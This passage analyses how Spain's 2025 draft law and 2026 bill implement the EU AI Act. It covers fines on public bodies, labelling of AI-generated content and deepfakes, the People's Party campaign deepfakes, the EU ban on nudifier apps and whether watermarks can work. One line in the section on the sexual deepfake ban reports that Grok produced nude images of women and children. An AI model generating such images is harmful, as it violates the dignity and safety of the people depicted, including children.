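The AI Act lets each member state decide whether its public bodies can be fined. Both Spanish texts ruled this out. If a ministry used a prohibited system, the supervisor would have declared the infringement, issued a warning and ordered the ministry to stop or to repair the effects. The bill applied the same rule to constitutional bodies and their regional equivalents.

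Critics could object that the state would have escaped penalties it imposed on companies, even though public bodies use AI in some of the most sensitive areas, such as policing and border control. The usual defence is that fining a ministry only moves public money from one account to another. That is a reasonable argument against fines, but without fines other forms of accountability matter more, and the bill also weakened those.

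Under the draft law, if senior officials had ignored technical reports or formal requests, the supervisor would have published a reprimand in the official gazette identifying the post responsible. Spain's 2018 data protection law contains a similar rule. The bill replaced this reprimand with a note in the decision that someone had ignored earlier warnings, without identifying who was responsible. The supervisor could still have informed the department in charge of staff, which would have decided whether to take disciplinary action.

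The bill added two measures for the central state administration, which the government said many participants in the public hearing had requested. The first was an inventory of the AI systems used in electronic administrative procedures. It would have covered more than high-risk systems, but it only had to list the companies and bodies involved and each system's category. The bill did not require an explanation of what a system did or how it affected decisions.

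The inventory also had wide exceptions. It left out systems for defence, national security and cybersecurity, as well as those for detecting fraud in benefits and social security contributions. Tax fraud systems could appear only in terms that did not reveal how they worked. Someone whose benefits stopped after a fraud check might therefore not have been able to find out from the inventory that the system existed, though there are good reasons not to publish the exact signs that trigger such a check. Regional and local governments, which run most schools and health services, did not have to take part.

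The second measure would have required each state body to have an AI delegate, a permanent employee who knew both the technology and the rules. The delegate would have overseen compliance and advised on whether a system might discriminate or affect fundamental rights. According to La Moncloa, the delegate would also have helped ministries start new AI projects. This could have created a conflict of interest, because delegates might have had to assess projects they had promoted, and the bill did not guarantee their independence. The bill left the details of the role, like those of the inventory, to later regulations, with no deadline.

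## Fines for unlabelled AI-generated content and deepfakes

Article 50 of the AI Act requires AI-generated content to be labelled, and the two Spanish texts added the penalty for failing to do so. Both classed a missing label as a serious infringement, but they differed on the size of the fine and on who could be fined.

### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 places one duty on the companies that make AI tools and another on those who use them. The provider of a tool that generates images, audio, video or text must mark the output so that software can detect that it is artificial. The mark can be a note in the file's metadata or a watermark, which is a faint pattern spread through the pixels or sound. It must be as effective and robust as technically feasible, taking cost into account. Tools that only help with standard editing, such as brightening a photo, are exempt.

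A deployer who uses AI to make a deepfake must clearly tell people so, at the latest when they first see or hear it. A notice at the end of a video therefore comes too late. The news site Crónica Económica said the duty covers footage of invented people as well as real ones, but the Act's definition is narrower. It requires a deepfake to resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events. An advertisement with an invented model in an invented kitchen would probably fall outside the definition, though the provider would still have to mark the file.

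If a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, the deployer must still disclose it but can do so in a way that does not spoil the work. AI-generated text needs a label only if it informs the public on matters of public interest. Even then, the publisher can omit the label if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper whose editor checks an AI-written election report can therefore publish it unlabelled.

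These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus kept that date with one narrow exception, according to *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin. The exception gave generative systems already on the market by then until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, according to *You talkin to me*, a guide by the law firm Ropes & Gray. It did not cover the deployer's duty to disclose deepfakes. The European Commission has published guidelines on Article 50, and a voluntary code of practice covers marking, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

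### The fine for a missing label

Crónica Económica reported that the draft law would punish a missing label with a fine of €500,000 to €7.5 million, or 1% to 2% of worldwide turnover for a company. This largely matches the draft's articles, but the exact minimum was €500,001, and the percentages applied only to companies with a turnover above €375 million, for which 2% exceeds €7.5 million. Most companies would have faced the fixed range. A company with a turnover of €2 billion would have faced a fine of €20 million to €40 million.

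The bill kept the €7.5 million but lowered the alternative to 1% of turnover and removed the minimum, so the same company would have paid at most €20 million.

The draft law let a small firm avoid the fine for a missing label by adding the label and paying for any damage. The bill was stricter in this one respect, because it treated a missing label as a serious infringement and small firms would have lost that option.

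The bill that the Congreso de los Diputados published also contained a drafting error. It linked the penalty for unmarked output to Article 50(1), which is about telling people that they are talking to a machine. The ministry's draft had correctly cited Article 50(2). The bill described the marking duty in words, so the intended duty was clear, but a provider could still have used the mistake to contest a fine.

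### Who could be fined

The draft law applied only to public bodies and "legal persons", such as companies, associations and political parties. The bill dropped that restriction and relied on the AI Act's definitions. The table shows the consequences for different people and bodies that make and post an unlabelled deepfake.

| Who posts it | Duty under the AI Act | Draft law (2025) | Bill (2026) |
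|---|---|---|---|
| Private individual, as a joke | None | No fine | No fine |
| Self-employed influencer, for pay | Must disclose | No fine | Up to 1% of turnover |
| Large company | Must disclose | €500,001 to €7.5 million, or 1% to 2% of turnover | Up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover |
| Political party | Must disclose | €500,001 to €7.5 million | Up to €7.5 million |
| Ministry or town council | Must disclose | Warning | Warning |

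A person who makes a deepfake of a neighbour for fun does not have to label it, because someone who uses AI for personal purposes is not a deployer. If the tool complies with the Act, the file will still carry the provider's hidden mark. The neighbour may also have a claim under the laws on honour, privacy or data protection.

The draft law left another gap for people who use AI professionally in their own name. An influencer paid to promote a product with a fake celebrity endorsement is a deployer under the Act, but the draft law would not have covered her unless she worked through a company. The bill closed this gap. Its rules on publishing penalties required supervisors to give AESIA the offender's identity only "when it is a legal person", which implies that individuals could be offenders too.

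The fine might not have deterred her, however. The lower of the two ceilings applies to small businesses, so an influencer with an annual turnover of €60,000 would have been fined at most €600.

Neither text covered people who only share a deepfake or platforms that host it, because they have not used an AI system to make it.

### The People's Party videos

When López presented the draft law on 11 March 2025, he called deepfakes a topical matter. Crónica Económica took this as a clear reference to AI videos that the PP had made against the Socialists. One, for International Women's Day, showed fake versions of Sánchez and his former transport minister, José Luis Ábalos, with a catalogue of women.

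The PP had no duty under Article 50 to label that video, because the article did not apply until seventeen months later. It did apply by the election campaign of autumn 2026. Between 14 and 17 October, the official accounts of the PP and its Madrid branch posted three AI images and a video of Sánchez on X without any label, according to *El PP fa la precampanya del 29-N amb fotomuntatges de Sánchez* (2026), on Ciberpoder.net. One image showed him kissing Ábalos and included an orange prison uniform. It parodied a photo of Sánchez kissing his wife, Begoña Gómez, that the PSOE was using in its campaign. The post had more than 2.8 million views within three days.

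If the bill had been in force, AESIA would first have had to decide whether the picture was a deepfake. The PP could have argued that nobody would mistake it for a real photograph and that it therefore needed no label. If AESIA had found that the picture could deceive people, the party would have had to label it, but the satire exception would have allowed a discreet label, such as a few words in the corner.

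The fine could then have reached €7.5 million. The turnover rule would probably not have mattered, because it applied to businesses. AESIA would have had to consider how many people saw the image and whether the party left out the label on purpose. The draft law set a minimum fine of €500,001, or about €300,000 if the party admitted responsibility and paid early. That is a lot for an unlabelled joke. The bill sets no minimum, which suits such cases better.

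A video that the PP released on 22 October is harder to defend as an obvious joke. According to Barrionuevo's *El PP defiende su vídeo 'deepfake' contra el PSOE con confesiones fabricadas* (2026), the video recreated the faces and voices of Gómez, the former Socialist prime minister José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero and four other Socialist figures, and showed them making confessions that the party had invented. The PP's spokesman, Borja Sémper, defended the originality of the idea. The party also justified the video as criticism of Sánchez's "hypocrisy", according to *El PP traspasa todos los límites al suplantar con IA la identidad* (2026), a report in the left-leaning outlet El Plural. The PSOE called the video "lamentable" and considered legal action.

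A clear label would have satisfied Article 50 even though the confessions were false, because the article does not require deepfakes to be fair or the people in them to have agreed to appear. The Socialists' main complaint, that the PP had attributed invented confessions to real people, would therefore have been a matter for the courts under the laws on honour and defamation.

The choice of supervisor would also have caused controversy. AESIA belongs to the digital ministry, so an agency under a Socialist minister would have been deciding whether to fine the main opposition party during an election. The Socialists would face the same problem under a PP government. The bill delayed AESIA's role in supervising election systems until the agency was more independent, but it set no such condition for labelling cases, so AESIA could have started fining parties over campaign videos as soon as the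 law took effect.

### The EU ban on sexual deepfakes

Labelling is no defence for sexual deepfakes made with the "nudifier" apps that the EU has banned. On 7 May 2026 the EU agreed to ban the sale and use of AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital said that Spain had proposed the change, with French support, after Grok, the AI assistant on X, produced nude images of women and children. Both bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

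The ban covers nudifier apps as well as the images they make, so these apps must stay off the market however well they mark the images. By contrast, Article 50 allows an app that makes fake videos of politicians if it marks its output.

The Spanish bill did not include penalties for the new bans, although Spain had promoted them. Ministers approved the bill nineteen days after the EU agreement, but its article on prohibited practices listed only the eight original ones. The cabinet could have named a supervisor for the new bans by itself, with AESIA in charge until then, but Congress would have had to amend the bill to introduce fines.

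### Two other Spanish proposals

A year before the draft law, Sumar, the left-wing alliance that governed with the PSOE, had proposed broader rules in the *Proposición de Ley Orgánica de regulación de las simulaciones de imágenes* (Congreso de los Diputados, 2024). The bill would have required anyone spreading an AI-generated image or voice of a real person to get that person's express consent or include a prominent warning, legible on the image itself or audible immediately before and after a recording. Clearly satirical or artistic works were exempt from the administrative penalties, so they would have needed no label under those rules, whereas Article 50 still requires one.

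The proposal went further than the AI Act in protecting the people depicted. They could have sued for a violation of their honour or image and asked a court for urgent removal. The proposal would also have made it a criminal insult to recreate someone's body or voice for public distribution without permission and with intent to damage their reputation. These rules were not limited to professional use, so they could have applied to the private individuals whom Article 50 leaves out.

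Sumar also wanted to make it an electoral offence to maliciously spread AI-altered images or audio of candidates between the calling of an election and the close of voting. The image of Sánchez and Ábalos appeared in that period, so a court might have had to decide whether it was malicious or legitimate mockery. The offence would not have protected non-candidates, such as a candidate's spouse.

The second proposal was part of the government's bill to protect children online. It would have changed the criminal code to punish people who spread realistic AI-generated sexual or seriously degrading images of someone without their consent. It would have protected adults as well as children, and labelling the images as AI-generated would not have made them lawful.

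Neither proposal became law. laSexta (2026) listed the bill on children and social media among those that lapsed when Sánchez called the election, and the dissolution also ended any remaining chance that Sumar's text would pass.

### Whether labels can work

Enrique Dans, a professor of innovation at IE University, criticised the Spanish plan in his newspaper column *Multas millonarias por deepfakes* (2025). He argued that people can erase or alter any digital mark, that the scope of the labelling duty is unclear and that compliance would burden small firms. He also thought that a fine from AESIA would do little about an election deepfake posted from a server abroad.

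He based part of his case on a maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of turnover for a missing label, but that is the ceiling for prohibited practices. He also described Spain as going further than the EU, although the labelling duty comes from the AI Act and Spain's maximum fine was lower than the Act's.

His point about marks is stronger. A screenshot doesn't copy a file's metadata, and many websites strip metadata from uploaded pictures. Watermarks in the pixels tend to survive cropping and compression better, but a determined person can weaken them by distorting the image or running it through another AI tool. Text is even harder to mark, because rewriting it changes the word patterns that carry the watermark. People can also switch off marking in some freely downloadable generators. A missing mark therefore doesn't prove that content was made without AI, but viewers may come to trust anything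 that has no label.

The visible label does not have this technical weakness, since it depends on the publisher and not on the file. When the PP posted its images in October, everyone could see which party was responsible for the missing label without using detection software. A fine could work against publishers like that, who can be identified and located and have the money to pay.

The law would do much less against anonymous accounts. *La campaña de la IA ya ha arrancado* (2026), by the fact-checkers at Maldita.es, describes AI videos they found early in the campaign that supported false claims of postal voting fraud. In one, an elderly woman hands her envelope to a postal worker, who puts it through a shredder. The AI Act covers foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. But a supervisor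 still has to find the person behind an account and collect the fine, so Dans is right that borders limit enforcement.

His argument about cost applies mainly to firms that build generators, because they need marking technology. A shop that uses someone else's tool to make a deepfake can comply by adding a line of text. The Commission's guidelines may reduce the uncertainty about scope, though some cases of heavy photo editing or doubtful satire will remain unclear.

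That uncertainty could also discourage free expression. A small satirical magazine might drop a joke if it could not tell whether a regulator would consider the image "evidently" satirical. Article 50 reduces this risk by requiring a notice rather than removal. The draft law's high minimum fine would still have given magazines more reason to be cautious, and the bill was better in this respect.

Dans would rather rely on digital education, more transparent platforms and international cooperation. These could reach content that fines cannot, and Spain could pursue them while still requiring labels. The EU's Digital Services Act already lists prominent labels on deepfakes among the measures that large platforms can take to reduce risks. Such labels would help with videos whose makers nobody can identify.
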